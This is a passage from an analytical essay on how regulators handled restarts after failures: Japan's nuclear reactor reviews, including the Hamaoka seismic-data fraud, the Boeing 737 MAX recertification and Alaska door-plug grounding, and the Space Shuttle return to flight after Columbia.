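The requirements are *performance-based*, which means the NRA states what a plant must be able to withstand and the operator chooses how to achieve it. One operator might build a seawall, while another relies more on watertight doors. This suits sites with different hazards, but reviewers have to judge a separate argument for each plant rather than just work through a checklist.

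Sendai 1, in the far south-west, was the first reactor to complete the process. Its owner, Kyushu Electric Power, applied on 8 July 2013. The NRA gave permission for the basic design in September 2014 and approved the construction plan in March 2015. The reactor restarted that August, after the host city and prefecture had consented, which is customary but not legally required.

Sendai was first partly because its owner, Kyushu Electric, agreed early to raise the plant's design basis ground motion from 540 to 620 gal, a unit of acceleration. The NRA then moved the plant to the front of the queue. This account comes from Tadahiro Katsuta of Meiji University, in *Japan's New Regulatory Standards for Nuclear Power and Reprocessing Plants* (2017). He notes that other companies were more cautious because a higher figure meant redesign, expense and delay. He also reports that some seismologists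 thought even 620 gal was too low.

### Deadlines for reactors already running

The NRA has continued to add requirements since 2013 and applies them to existing plants, but a new requirement does not automatically shut a running reactor. The commissioners set a deadline for meeting each one. According to Yamanaka, they give most weight to the risk of waiting and then consider how long operators need to do the work. He says they allow time because otherwise every proposal for a new rule would turn into an argument about closing plants.

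The deadlines varied with the hazard. Operators had about a year to prepare for heavier falls of volcanic ash, and at least five years to bring certain fire sensors into line with the fire code. The NRA allowed no grace period for its rule on a type of grid fault that had gone undetected at an American plant in 2012. It issued that rule in July 2014, when no Japanese reactor was running, so the immediate deadline did not reduce the electricity supply.

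Some of the new requirements came out of the reviews. The ash rule began with a public comment on the NRA's review of the Mihama 3 reactor. While examining TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the NRA concluded that reactors needed a better way to relieve pressure in the containment, and it added this to the rules for other reactors. The standard could therefore rise while an operator was waiting for a decision.

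The best-known deadline is for the *specialised safety facility*, a backup site with its own control room, power supply and pumps. It might stand 100 metres from the reactor, so that a deliberate aircraft crash would not destroy both. At first every plant had to have one by July 2018, five years after the rules took effect. The NRA later moved the deadline to five years after it approved each plant's main construction plan, reasoning that nobody could settle the backup's details before the main plant's.

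By the end of March 2019, thirteen reactors had approved construction plans, but none had finished its backup facility. Operators asked for more time that April, and the NRA refused. Sendai 1's deadline was 17 March 2020. Kyushu Electric shut it down that month, making it the first reactor in Japan to stop because its backup facility was unfinished. The company restarted it in November, once the facility was complete.

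To restart after that second halt, Kyushu Electric had to fix only the cause, by finishing the missing facility. It did not have to prove its seismic case again. The episode also shows that the NRA was prepared to enforce a grace period it had granted, which matters in any scheme that lets an activity resume on a promise of later work.

### The record so far

The NRA had accepted applications to review 26 reactors at 16 sites by early 2017, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. Tomari 3 became the 18th reactor to pass when the NRA approved it in July 2025, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *The regulator has determined that Tomari 3 complies with safety standards* (2025). The NRA has refused one reactor, Tsuruga 2.

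Japan's industry ministry, METI, counted fourteen restarted reactors by August 2025 in *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 became the fifteenth in January 2026, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). The other three approved reactors were still shut.

The dates in the table below come mainly from that article, from the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Status of Applications for Review of Commercial Power Reactors* (2015) and from JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026).

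| Reactor | Applied | Outcome | Time from application to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | July 2013 | Restarted August 2015 | 2 years 1 month |
| Takahama 3 | July 2013 | Restarted January 2016 | 2 years 6 months |
| Ikata 3 | July 2013 | Restarted August 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| Ohi 3 | July 2013 | Restarted March 2018 | 4 years 8 months |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | September 2013 | Restarted January 2026 | 12 years 4 months |
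| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Approved July 2025; restart expected in 2027 | 12 years to approval |
| Tokai 2 | May 2014 | Approved September 2018; still shut in August 2026 | 4 years 4 months to approval |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused November 2024 | 9 years |
| Hamaoka 4 | February 2014 | Application withdrawn September 2026 | 12 years 7 months |

All ten reactors in the first day's applications were pressurised water reactors, a different type from the boiling water reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA gave pressurised water reactors five more years to install some equipment, including filtered vents. No boiling water reactor restarted until Onagawa 2 in October 2024, more than nine years after Sendai 1.

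Tsuruga 2 failed the rule on faults because its owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out that a nearby fault was active and extended beneath the reactor building. The NRA did not have to prove that the fault would move. The regulator had earlier interrupted the review after finding that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents. If Japan had required only a remedy for the causes of the Fukushima accident, the fault might never have been examined, since a seawall and spare generators do not protect against a fault beneath the building.

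### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: barred after passing

TEPCO, the company responsible for Fukushima Daiichi, also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant in Niigata Prefecture. In September 2013, TEPCO applied to restart units 6 and 7. The NRA approved their basic design in December 2017, and by the end of October 2020 unit 7 had all three decisions it needed.

In September 2020 a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room. TEPCO told the NRA's staff soon afterwards, but the public heard of it only in January 2021. Inspectors then found that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order in several places, sometimes for more than a month, and that TEPCO had not provided adequate substitutes. The NRA put the failings in its most serious category.

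In April 2021 the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which also barred it from operating a reactor there, because loading a reactor requires moving fuel. The NRA lifted the order in December 2023, after follow-up inspections convinced it that the company had corrected the failings and could keep them corrected. It also reassessed whether TEPCO was fit to run a reactor. Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, after the prefecture's governor agreed.

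The NRA's approvals remained in force throughout, and TEPCO did not have to resubmit its earthquake or tsunami analysis. This was the more thorough kind of cause-specific remedy, because the regulator examined the management that had left the detectors broken as well as the detectors themselves. The bar lasted about 32 months, longer than the 25 months Sendai 1 took to go from application to restart.

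The case also shows a limit of the full review. Reviewers had examined the plant's design and its written programmes for operating safely, but they could not tell from these whether a guard would notice someone using another person's identity card, or whether anyone would repair a detector promptly. Inspectors learned that by watching how the company behaved.

### Hamaoka: a review of selected data

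Hamaoka is a harder case because the misconduct was in the application itself. The plant stands on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres from Tokyo, close to the Nankai Trough, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, so the design basis ground motion is probably the most important number in its application. Chubu Electric applied to restart unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015. The NRA broadly approved the ground motion figure in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

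Chubu Electric had told the regulator that it reached the figure by calculating 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions for each case, then using the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". A committee of outside lawyers found that employees had instead picked the wave they wanted and then chosen the other 19 so that the first appeared closest to the average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee judged that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, including false explanations and concealment.

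An example with invented figures shows why this was hard to see. Suppose many calculations give peak shaking between 800 and 1,600 gal, with an average near 1,200. An engineer who wants 900 can select a result of 900 as the representative wave, then search for 19 others that bring the average of all 20 to about 900. A reviewer who sees only those 20 results will find that the representative wave matches their average. The reviewer never receives the discarded results, which would reveal the trick. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu Electric's contractor selected favourable data from more than 1,000 points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

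In February 2025, a whistleblower from outside Chubu Electric told the NRA about the fraud. The NRA asked the company for materials and an explanation, and the company acknowledged the misconduct in December. The NRA then suspended its review, and the company made the matter public on 5 January 2026. Yamanaka, by then the NRA's chairman, called it "outrageous" and said that the review, including the parts already approved, would have to start again or might end in rejection, according to the Associated Press's *Japan's nuclear watchdog halts plant's reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026).

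The formal decision on 14 January was more measured. The NRA paused the review, ordered on-site inspections and gave Chubu Electric until 31 March to explain the cause, according to The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026). As another check on the extent of condition, it began looking for similar misconduct at other operators, according to the campaign group WISE International (2026).

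The inspections also showed that Chubu Electric had overwritten data after the NRA began investigating, and in July Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

The lawyers' committee concluded in its September 2026 report that the falsification had begun by about 2012, and that staff had felt under pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Senior managers had dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021. The president and the chairman resigned, and on 25 September the company said that it had withdrawn both applications. The NRA told Jiji Press that no operator had withdrawn an application over misconduct before (*Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*).

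If Chubu Electric applies again, the review will start from the beginning. That is a severe penalty for an operator that has already spent more than ten years in the process, and it makes sense only under full relicensing, where the reviewer judges the whole plant on documents the company prepared. Proof that the company lied about the most important figure gives the reviewer reason to doubt the rest.

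Since then, government action has concerned the company's management. On 6 November the industry ministry ordered Chubu Electric to improve its operations, as The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports. The company's improvement plan does not reopen the review. Chubu Electric submitted the plan on 26 November and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

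The slow review is at most a partial explanation for the fraud. The committee found that delay had put pressure on staff, but the falsification began by about 2012, before the new rules took effect and before Chubu Electric had applied. The long review also left time for the falsification to be exposed. Chubu Electric had hoped to finish the main remaining stages by the spring of 2026, and a faster process might have let the reactors restart on a false figure before anyone spoke up.

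A review that covers many subjects may not examine each one closely. The NRA required more than almost any cause-specific remedy would have, yet it accepted a false ground motion figure because it checked calculations that the operator had selected. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, told The Japan News that the work needs such specialised expertise that misconduct could grow where a company lacked internal oversight. A regulator also has difficulty detecting such misconduct unless it repeats some of the calculations from the raw data or asks for the discarded results.

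### Too slow, or too narrow?

In 2013 the regulator expected to spend about six months on each plant and perhaps a little over three years on all of them, according to Eco-Business' *Japan nuclear operators file for plant safety checks, but early restarts unlikely*. Sendai 1, the fastest, took 14 months to get its first permission, while Tomari 3 took 12 years. The delay cost money because utilities had to burn imported fuel instead. Japan ran a record trade deficit, and Kyushu Electric alone was losing more than $2 billion a year before Sendai restarted, according to Katsuta.

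Defenders of the review can point to safety improvements made during it. At Tomari, Hokkaido Electric had built a seawall 16.5 metres high and agreed to raise it to 19 metres on the NRA's recommendation. The company also raised the ground motion that the plant must withstand from 550 to 693 gal. Quick approval of the original plan would have left the plant with weaker protection against tsunamis and earthquakes.

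The NRA wasn't responsible for all of the delay either. It approved Tokai 2 in September 2018, but the reactor was still shut almost eight years later, with safety work due to finish in December 2026. These points explain part of the delay, but they do not show that 12 years was necessary or that the NRA could not have found Tomari's weaknesses sooner.

A law now in full effect also lets operators add the time a reactor spends in review to its 60-year operating limit, so a long review no longer has to shorten the reactor's working life. Time lost through the operator's own fault does not count, which will probably exclude Hamaoka, according to Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化* (in Japanese).

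Other critics think the review leaves out too much. Katsuta objected that pressurised water reactors had extra time to install filtered vents, even though France, Germany and Sweden had fitted such vents to reactors of every type. The NRA answered that pressurised water reactors have larger containments, which would take longer to fail.

He also questioned how the NRA had dealt with volcanoes at Sendai. The Aira caldera, a large volcanic crater, is 53 kilometres from the plant, and flows of hot gas and ash from past eruptions had come within 5 kilometres of the site. Kyushu Electric argued that catastrophic eruptions happen roughly every 90,000 years, that the last was 30,000 years ago, and that scientists could predict the next. The NRA accepted that prediction was possible, but many volcanologists disagreed. The later ash rule partly addresses this concern by requiring plants to keep their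 power and cooling during heavy ashfall, though it would not help a plant in the path of a flow.

The most persistent complaint is about evacuation. The NRA reviews the plant and its operator, while local governments write the evacuation plans. After Fukushima, the planning zone grew from about 10 kilometres around a plant to 30. The Sendai reactor restarted even though the governor of Kagoshima Prefecture had declared that 10 kilometres was enough for hospitals and care homes. That decision cut the number of these institutions that needed a plan from 244 to 17.

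METI answers that other bodies do this work. Councils in 13 regions bring together municipalities, ministries and the Cabinet Office to draw up and confirm the plans, and they also hold drills. A 2024 drill in Kagoshima involved 294 organisations and about 4,820 residents. This addresses the criticism that nobody checks the plans, but the NRA's approval still does not depend on a workable plan. A reactor can therefore meet every 2013 requirement while the arrangements for people living nearby remain weak.

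## The Boeing 737 MAX: how far beyond the fault should the review go?

The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service under a standard between the FDA's and Japan's. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, and the same flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft fly again, it made Boeing fix that software and several other faults found during the review. It did not recertify the whole aircraft, although some victims' families asked it to.

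### The software behind the crashes

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This affects how the aircraft handles at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In a few situations outside normal flight, such as close to a stall, the control column would feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing solved this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder.

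The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft has two. In *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, FAA (2020) describes what could happen if that sensor gave a false high reading:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilots raised the nose again with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser.
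3. When they released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.
4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupts a nose-down command to the stabiliser. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was operating, because a pilot at a high angle of attack is usually already pulling back.

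Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor on the aircraft. Nine days later the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure, and the 737 MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), Boeing and the FAA had judged the risk did not justify doing more in the meantime. An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019, and its draft report implied that assumptions about pilot reaction times were faulty. Managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people.

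The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after flight data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. Its order the previous November had also been a cause-specific remedy, but a weak one, because it changed how pilots were to respond to the fault without fixing the fault in the aircraft.

### What had to change before flight

The US grounding ended on 18 November 2020. It lasted 20 months, the longest grounding of any jetliner in US history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

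The FAA required the repairs in an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The table draws on that directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), and on the agency's summary.

| Required before flight | Connection with the crashes |
|---|---|
| New software that compares both sensors, allows one MCAS activation per high-angle event and limits how far it can move the stabiliser | Corrects the immediate cause |
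| A cross-check between the two flight control computers, in the same software | Beyond it: guards against a rare computer fault found during the review |
| Display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree | Corrects a related fault: the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge |
| Greater separation of the wires that control the stabiliser | Beyond it: the wiring broke an existing rule |
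| Eight new or revised emergency procedures | Deals with the crews' difficulty in responding |
| A sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft | The test looks for faults like Lion Air's miscalibrated sensor |
| Stricter limits on departing with certain equipment out of order | Keeps an aircraft on the ground after MCAS has failed |
| New pilot training, including time in a simulator | Deals with the crews' difficulty in responding; the FAA required it separately |

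Boeing first focused its repair on the conditions under which MCAS switched on and reset, but as testing went on, the FAA examined the broader system that MCAS belongs to. The two then reviewed the safety analysis together and found an extremely unlikely computer failure that pilots could survive only by acting in time. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Senate Investigators Fault FAA Over Boeing Jet, Safety* reports on what is apparently the same flaw, which the FAA credited one of its own pilots with finding and which took Boeing months more to fix.

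During the public consultation, one commenter objected to separating the wires because they could not see how this would prevent the repeated nose-down commands that the directive was meant to stop. A short circuit in those wires could make the stabiliser run continuously in one direction, and the commenter thought Boeing should correct this separate failure only on new aircraft. The FAA replied that the wires did not comply with its separation standard and had to be moved.

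In the terms used for the lift, the FAA was checking the extent of condition. It asked what else could move the stabiliser without a command from the pilots, and said the directive covered "other related scenarios" as well as the accidents. Less closely related faults did not block the restart. The air traffic controllers' union complained that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, disconnects with a flashing red light but no sound, and another commenter wanted pilots to be able to silence the overspeed warning. The agency called both points unrelated to the unsafe condition and changed nothing. It dealt with poorly bonded panels around the engines, which might not shield the wiring beneath them, in a separate directive with the same title, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020).

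The FAA did change who checked the work. Regulators often let a manufacturer's own staff confirm that parts of a design meet the rules, but the FAA made all those decisions on the MCAS changes itself. It also appointed a board of experts, some from NASA and the US Air Force, who had played no part in the original certification. The board listed findings that had to be settled before the aircraft returned to service, and the FAA says it and Boeing settled all of them to the board's satisfaction.

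### A changed design or a new aircraft?

A *type certificate* is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. Every 737, from the first model of the 1960s to the MAX, shares one. Sections 21.19 and 21.101 of the US aviation rules allow this. A manufacturer that changes an approved design needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate substantially the whole aircraft again. Otherwise the regulator examines mainly the changes and the parts they affect. These must generally meet current rules, but older rules can still apply to minor changes, to unaffected parts, and where meeting the new rule would be impractical or add little to safety.

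The rule has a reasonable basis, because a wing that has flown safely for decades is better understood than a new one. It also saves the manufacturer money and lets airlines move pilots between versions with little retraining. But an old part may behave differently once a new one is attached. MCAS was a new function added to an existing trim system, and it took away a protection that pilots of earlier 737s had.

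The families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, the controllers' union and others told the FAA that the MAX should not have been certified as a derivative of the older 737. Several commenters wanted it recertified under a new type certificate. Much of the argument concerned the cockpit alerts. Current rules require warnings to reach the crew through at least two senses and designers to minimise false alarms. The MAX is exempt from parts of those rules. In both crashes, one bad sensor set off several alerts at once, and according to the FAA's summary, the crews could not manage them while also dealing with the moving stabiliser.

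The agency answered that the alerting system was much the same as the 737 NG's, which had a reliable and safe record. That is weak evidence, because the NG has no MCAS to push the nose down while the alarms are sounding. A better argument is that the new software stops the repeated nose-down commands, which had added most to the crew's workload, and that the FAA tested the remaining workload with crews in simulators.

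The FAA's only response to these comments about the type certificate was that they called for broader reform of its rules and did not concern correcting the unsafe condition. This explains why the agency would not use an airworthiness directive to order recertification, but it leaves open whether a fresh examination would have found anything. By keeping the old certificate, the FAA also kept the old standards, and it acknowledged that some of the rules it applied to the MAX were earlier versions of the current ones. A new certificate would have been much closer to full relicensing and would probably have kept the aircraft grounded for years longer.

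### Europe's later release

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. In September 2020 it had joined the FAA, Canada and Brazil in testing the new procedures and training, and the FAA says all the authorities reviewed identical data from Boeing. EASA also did its own design review, which started with MCAS and extended to the rest of the flight controls.

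EASA required nearly the same repairs. It also allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence false warnings from the *stick shaker*, the device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and temporarily barred airlines from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

The two agencies weighed the same facts differently. The FAA had considered the circuit breaker and rejected it because not every pilot could easily reach the breakers from a normal seated position, and a pilot who pulled the wrong one might create another hazard. But pilots' unions had argued that a column shaking without cause for the rest of a flight was a serious distraction.

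The FAA and EASA also differed over a third source of angle-of-attack data. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the new software switches MCAS off when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. About thirty people and organisations commented on this, many in favour of a third sensor. The FAA thought two were enough because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. EASA let the aircraft return without a third source but got Boeing to commit to developing one afterwards. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to add an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall warnings across the MAX fleet, on a timetable tied to the approval of the largest model, the 737-10. The FAA had thought both measures unnecessary in 2020, and neither kept the aircraft grounded.

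### The coached test

A month after the US cleared the MAX to fly again, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "improperly influenced" at least one official recertification test, which concerned pilots' reaction times. Boeing and the FAA had long assumed that a pilot would recognise a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, and MCAS had been certified partly on such assumptions.

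A whistleblower told the committee that Boeing officials had told the test pilots beforehand to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the thumb switch for electric trim. One pilot then reacted in about four seconds, while another, in a separate test, took about 16, according to VOA's *Boeing 'Inappropriately Coached' Pilots in 737 MAX Testing, US Senate Report Says*. The committee said that an interview with an FAA staff member corroborated the account. It concluded that Boeing and FAA officials had "established a predetermined outcome" to confirm the old assumption.

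If the account is right, the prompt removed most of the delay that the test was supposed to measure. A pilot in a real emergency has to work out what is going wrong before choosing a control, and that takes most of the time. A pilot who already knows which switch to press can skip that step. The aircraft would have passed without being made safer and without anyone falsifying data.

The whistleblower also ran informal tests with three crews in a 737 NG simulator, which had no MCAS. The crews needed seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered the aircraft. Some news reports confused these crews with the pilots in the official test. The informal results are a reason to doubt the four-second figure, but three crews in an older simulator cannot establish a better one.

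The FAA said the committee's report "contains a number of unsubstantiated allegations" and that its own review had been thorough and deliberate. It also pointed to the separate computer flaw its pilot had found. Boeing said it took the findings seriously and would review the report, but did not comment on the specific claims.

The committee could not settle the matter. It had received documents late or not at all, partly because of a criminal investigation, and a government lawyer stopped an FAA employee, believed to be one of the pilots, from answering questions about the test. Sources also disagree about the test's date. Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing 'inappropriately coached' FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020) puts it in July 2019, but the committee's report, as quoted in WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*, says it took place over a year after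 the second crash, which would mean spring 2020 or later.

The release probably did not depend on this one result. The FAA required a design that lets pilots control the aircraft with the column alone after any foreseeable failure of the system, so safety no longer depends on quick use of the trim switches. Airline crews from several countries also tried the new procedures in September 2020, with foreign regulators taking part. If Boeing had kept the old design and offered only better training, the judgment of whether the aircraft was safe enough to fly could have depended on a coached reaction time.

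### A panel without its bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737-9, one of the MAX models, as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening left for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back.

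The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug. Alaska and United Airlines both found loose hardware on other aircraft in their fleets. On 24 January the agency approved a procedure for inspecting the plugs and repairing them where necessary. The first aircraft carried passengers again two days later, about three weeks after the grounding. The remedy was cause-specific, and each aircraft could return once it had passed the inspection.

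The FAA restricted the factory for longer. When it approved the inspections, it also refused to let Boeing increase production, which in effect capped the MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Airlines could check the bolts on aircraft they already owned, but those checks gave no assurance about aircraft Boeing had yet to build. The FAA tied any increase to improvements in quality, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. Boeing entered 2026 under that limit and planned to reach 47 a month during the year, which would also need the FAA's agreement. The cap has therefore worked somewhat like a staged restart, although Boeing never had to stop production.

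A new type certificate in 2020 would not have prevented the Alaska accident. The design was sound as long as workers fitted the four bolts it called for, and the aircraft that lacked them was not built until 2023. The FAA could not have found that assembly error by re-examining the drawings, wiring and software, however carefully it did so.

Inspecting the finished aircraft did not catch the fault either. Cabin panels cover the place where the bolts should be by the time an aircraft is ready for delivery. When the FAA lifted the grounding, it kept the power to certify each newly built MAX as fit to fly and promised "in-person, individual reviews", according to its timeline of the case (FAA, 2020). It still held that power in October 2023, when Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines.

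A review of how Boeing built its aircraft would have had a better chance. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that Boeing had not given its workers adequate training, guidance and supervision in recording and replacing the parts they removed. It also faulted the FAA's inspections for failing to make Boeing correct repeated problems of this kind. In December 2019, before the 2020 release, former factory manager Ed Pierson told a House committee that he had urged Boeing in 2018 to stop the production line because tired workers and a rushed schedule were putting quality at risk.

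Nobody can say whether inspectors acting on that warning in 2020 would have noticed the weakness in how workers recorded removed parts, or whether a correction would have lasted until 2023. The inspectors would have had to watch the work being done and compare it with the paperwork, as Japanese inspectors had to do with the guards at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. They would also have had to keep coming back, because Boeing kept hiring workers and changing its production rate after the MAX returned to service.

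## The Space Shuttle after Columbia: repairs before flight, recertification later

After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators asked for both standards, one after the other. They wanted NASA to complete a list of repairs and reforms before the Shuttle flew again, and to recertify the whole vehicle if it was to fly beyond 2010. NASA completed most of the list and flew the Shuttle until July 2011, apparently without ever recertifying it.

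### Foam, and missing checks and balances

The Shuttle's crew travelled in the orbiter, a winged craft that launched attached to a large, foam-insulated fuel tank called the External Tank. During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off near the struts joining the tank to the orbiter and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. That edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, which protects the wing from the heat of re-entry. When Columbia returned on 1 February, superheated air entered the hole and melted the aluminium structure inside until the wing failed, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which later checked NASA's repairs. All seven astronauts died.

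The Columbia Accident Investigation Board decided early on that the accident was probably not a random event, so it widened its inquiry to NASA's history, culture and budgets, according to its summary, published by Spaceflight Now. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances".

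Managers responsible for the Shuttle's budget and schedule also controlled its technical requirements, so they could waive a requirement that was delaying a launch. The timetable for building the International Space Station put pressure on that schedule. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA decided not to ask other government agencies to help assess the orbiter's condition.

### Fifteen conditions before flight, fourteen later

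The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and marked 15 for completion before the next flight. *A Look Ahead* (2003), the last part of its report, lists all 29. Eight of the 15 dealt with debris, the orbiter's heat protection, or images that would reveal damage. The other seven were more varied and included training managers for emergencies and requiring two people to be present whenever workers sealed part of the vehicle.

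One of the seven concerned the bolt catchers, which had played no part in the accident. Bolts attached each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets to the tank, and when a booster separated, a catcher had to contain the largest bolt, which weighed about 30 kilograms. NASA required the catchers to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load it expected. In tests during the investigation, they withstood only 0.956 times that load, so the catchers on Columbia's last flight could have failed under it. As with the 737 MAX's wiring, the investigators thought this unrelated fault serious enough to fix before flight.

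For the organisational causes, the Board required only a detailed plan from NASA before the next flight. The plan had to cover an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements, a safety organisation independent of the Shuttle programme, and a stronger office for coordinating the vehicle's parts. The Board thought that making these changes would take longer than flights could reasonably be delayed.

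Recertification had the latest deadline. Before operating the Shuttle beyond 2010, NASA was to "develop and conduct a vehicle recertification at the material, component, subsystem, and system levels". This would have been nearly as broad as full relicensing, but the reason for it was the Shuttle's age. The orbiters were 10 to 20 years old, and NASA was considering flying them until 2020 or later. The Board had found that the carbon panels were losing mass and that NASA had put off investigating signs of corrosion. NASA had carried out a ten-year review after losing the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the Board thought the review had lacked rigour.

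The investigation had already found the kind of problem that such a review might find. Tests showed that several of the rings attaching the boosters to the tank were well below the required strength. Shortly before Columbia's last launch, the chair of a NASA meeting responded by lowering the required safety factor from 1.4 to 1.25, after a cursory briefing and without a full technical review.

The Board also expected NASA's attention to safety to fade with time, as it had before. It admitted that nobody had settled how to follow up on the later organisational and cultural reforms, and said that enforcing them was ultimately up to the White House and Congress.

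### Twelve met, three not

NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised to carry out the Board's recommendations to the letter, according to Spaceflight Now. He appointed the Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check the 15 that were due before flight. In June 2005 it found that NASA had met the intent of 12. The other three all concerned the danger that had destroyed Columbia:

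- *Stopping debris from the tank.* NASA had removed the foam that hit Columbia and added heaters to prevent ice, but the Task Group concluded that the tank would always shed debris, perhaps in pieces large enough to do significant damage. The tank's engineers had met the debris limits they were given, but those limits turned out not to match what the orbiter could withstand.
- *Making the orbiter tougher.* NASA made some improvements but abandoned its long-term plan after the president decided in January 2004 to retire the Shuttle by 2010.
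- *Repairing damage in orbit.* A narrow majority of the Task Group thought that a repair method counted only if NASA had tested it enough to rely on it in an emergency. None of the methods had reached that point.

The Task Group did not say whether the Shuttle was safe to fly, because it considered that decision NASA's alone. SpaceNews reported that the launch was now up to O'Keefe's successor, Michael Griffin. NASA therefore both operated the Shuttle and had the authority to end the halt, with only the White House and Congress above it.

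The case for flying relied on several partial measures working together. The tank would shed less foam, new cameras and sensors would look for damage, and a stranded crew could shelter on the Space Station until a rescue. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the Task Group thought progress in reducing debris had made in-flight repair less urgent. The Shuttle programme acknowledged that debris could still do critical damage and wrote a rationale for accepting that risk.

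Requiring NASA to meet all of the Board's recommendations in full before flying might have grounded the Shuttle permanently. The Task Group described a few of them as bordering on the impossible, and nobody knew how to build a tank that shed no foam. But NASA gave up the long-term work on toughening the orbiter because the Shuttle had too few years left to justify it, not because the work was impossible.

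Seven of the Task Group's 26 members were much more critical. Harwood (2005) reported in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* that they blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and a decline in engineering rigour. In their annex to the final report, published by SpaceRef, they argued that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations and missed chances to deal with the organisational failings behind them. They wrote this before the Shuttle flew again, but the final report came out on 17 August 2005, three weeks after the launch.

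### The foam comes off again

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, almost 30 months after the loss of Columbia. Its tank shed several large pieces of foam. Engineers had expected the largest to be about the size of a marshmallow, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. The large pieces came off at a point in the climb when they posed little risk to the orbiter, and Discovery returned safely.

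NASA (2007), in its final account of the return to flight, traces the most prominent foam loss to the protuberance air load ramp, a foam structure on a different part of the tank from the foam that hit Columbia. The most likely cause was a failure mechanism that engineers had not recognised, involving pressure and temperature changes when ground crews filled the tank with very cold fuel. NASA learned more about it by examining foam from another tank that crews had filled for Discovery's launch before NASA replaced it.

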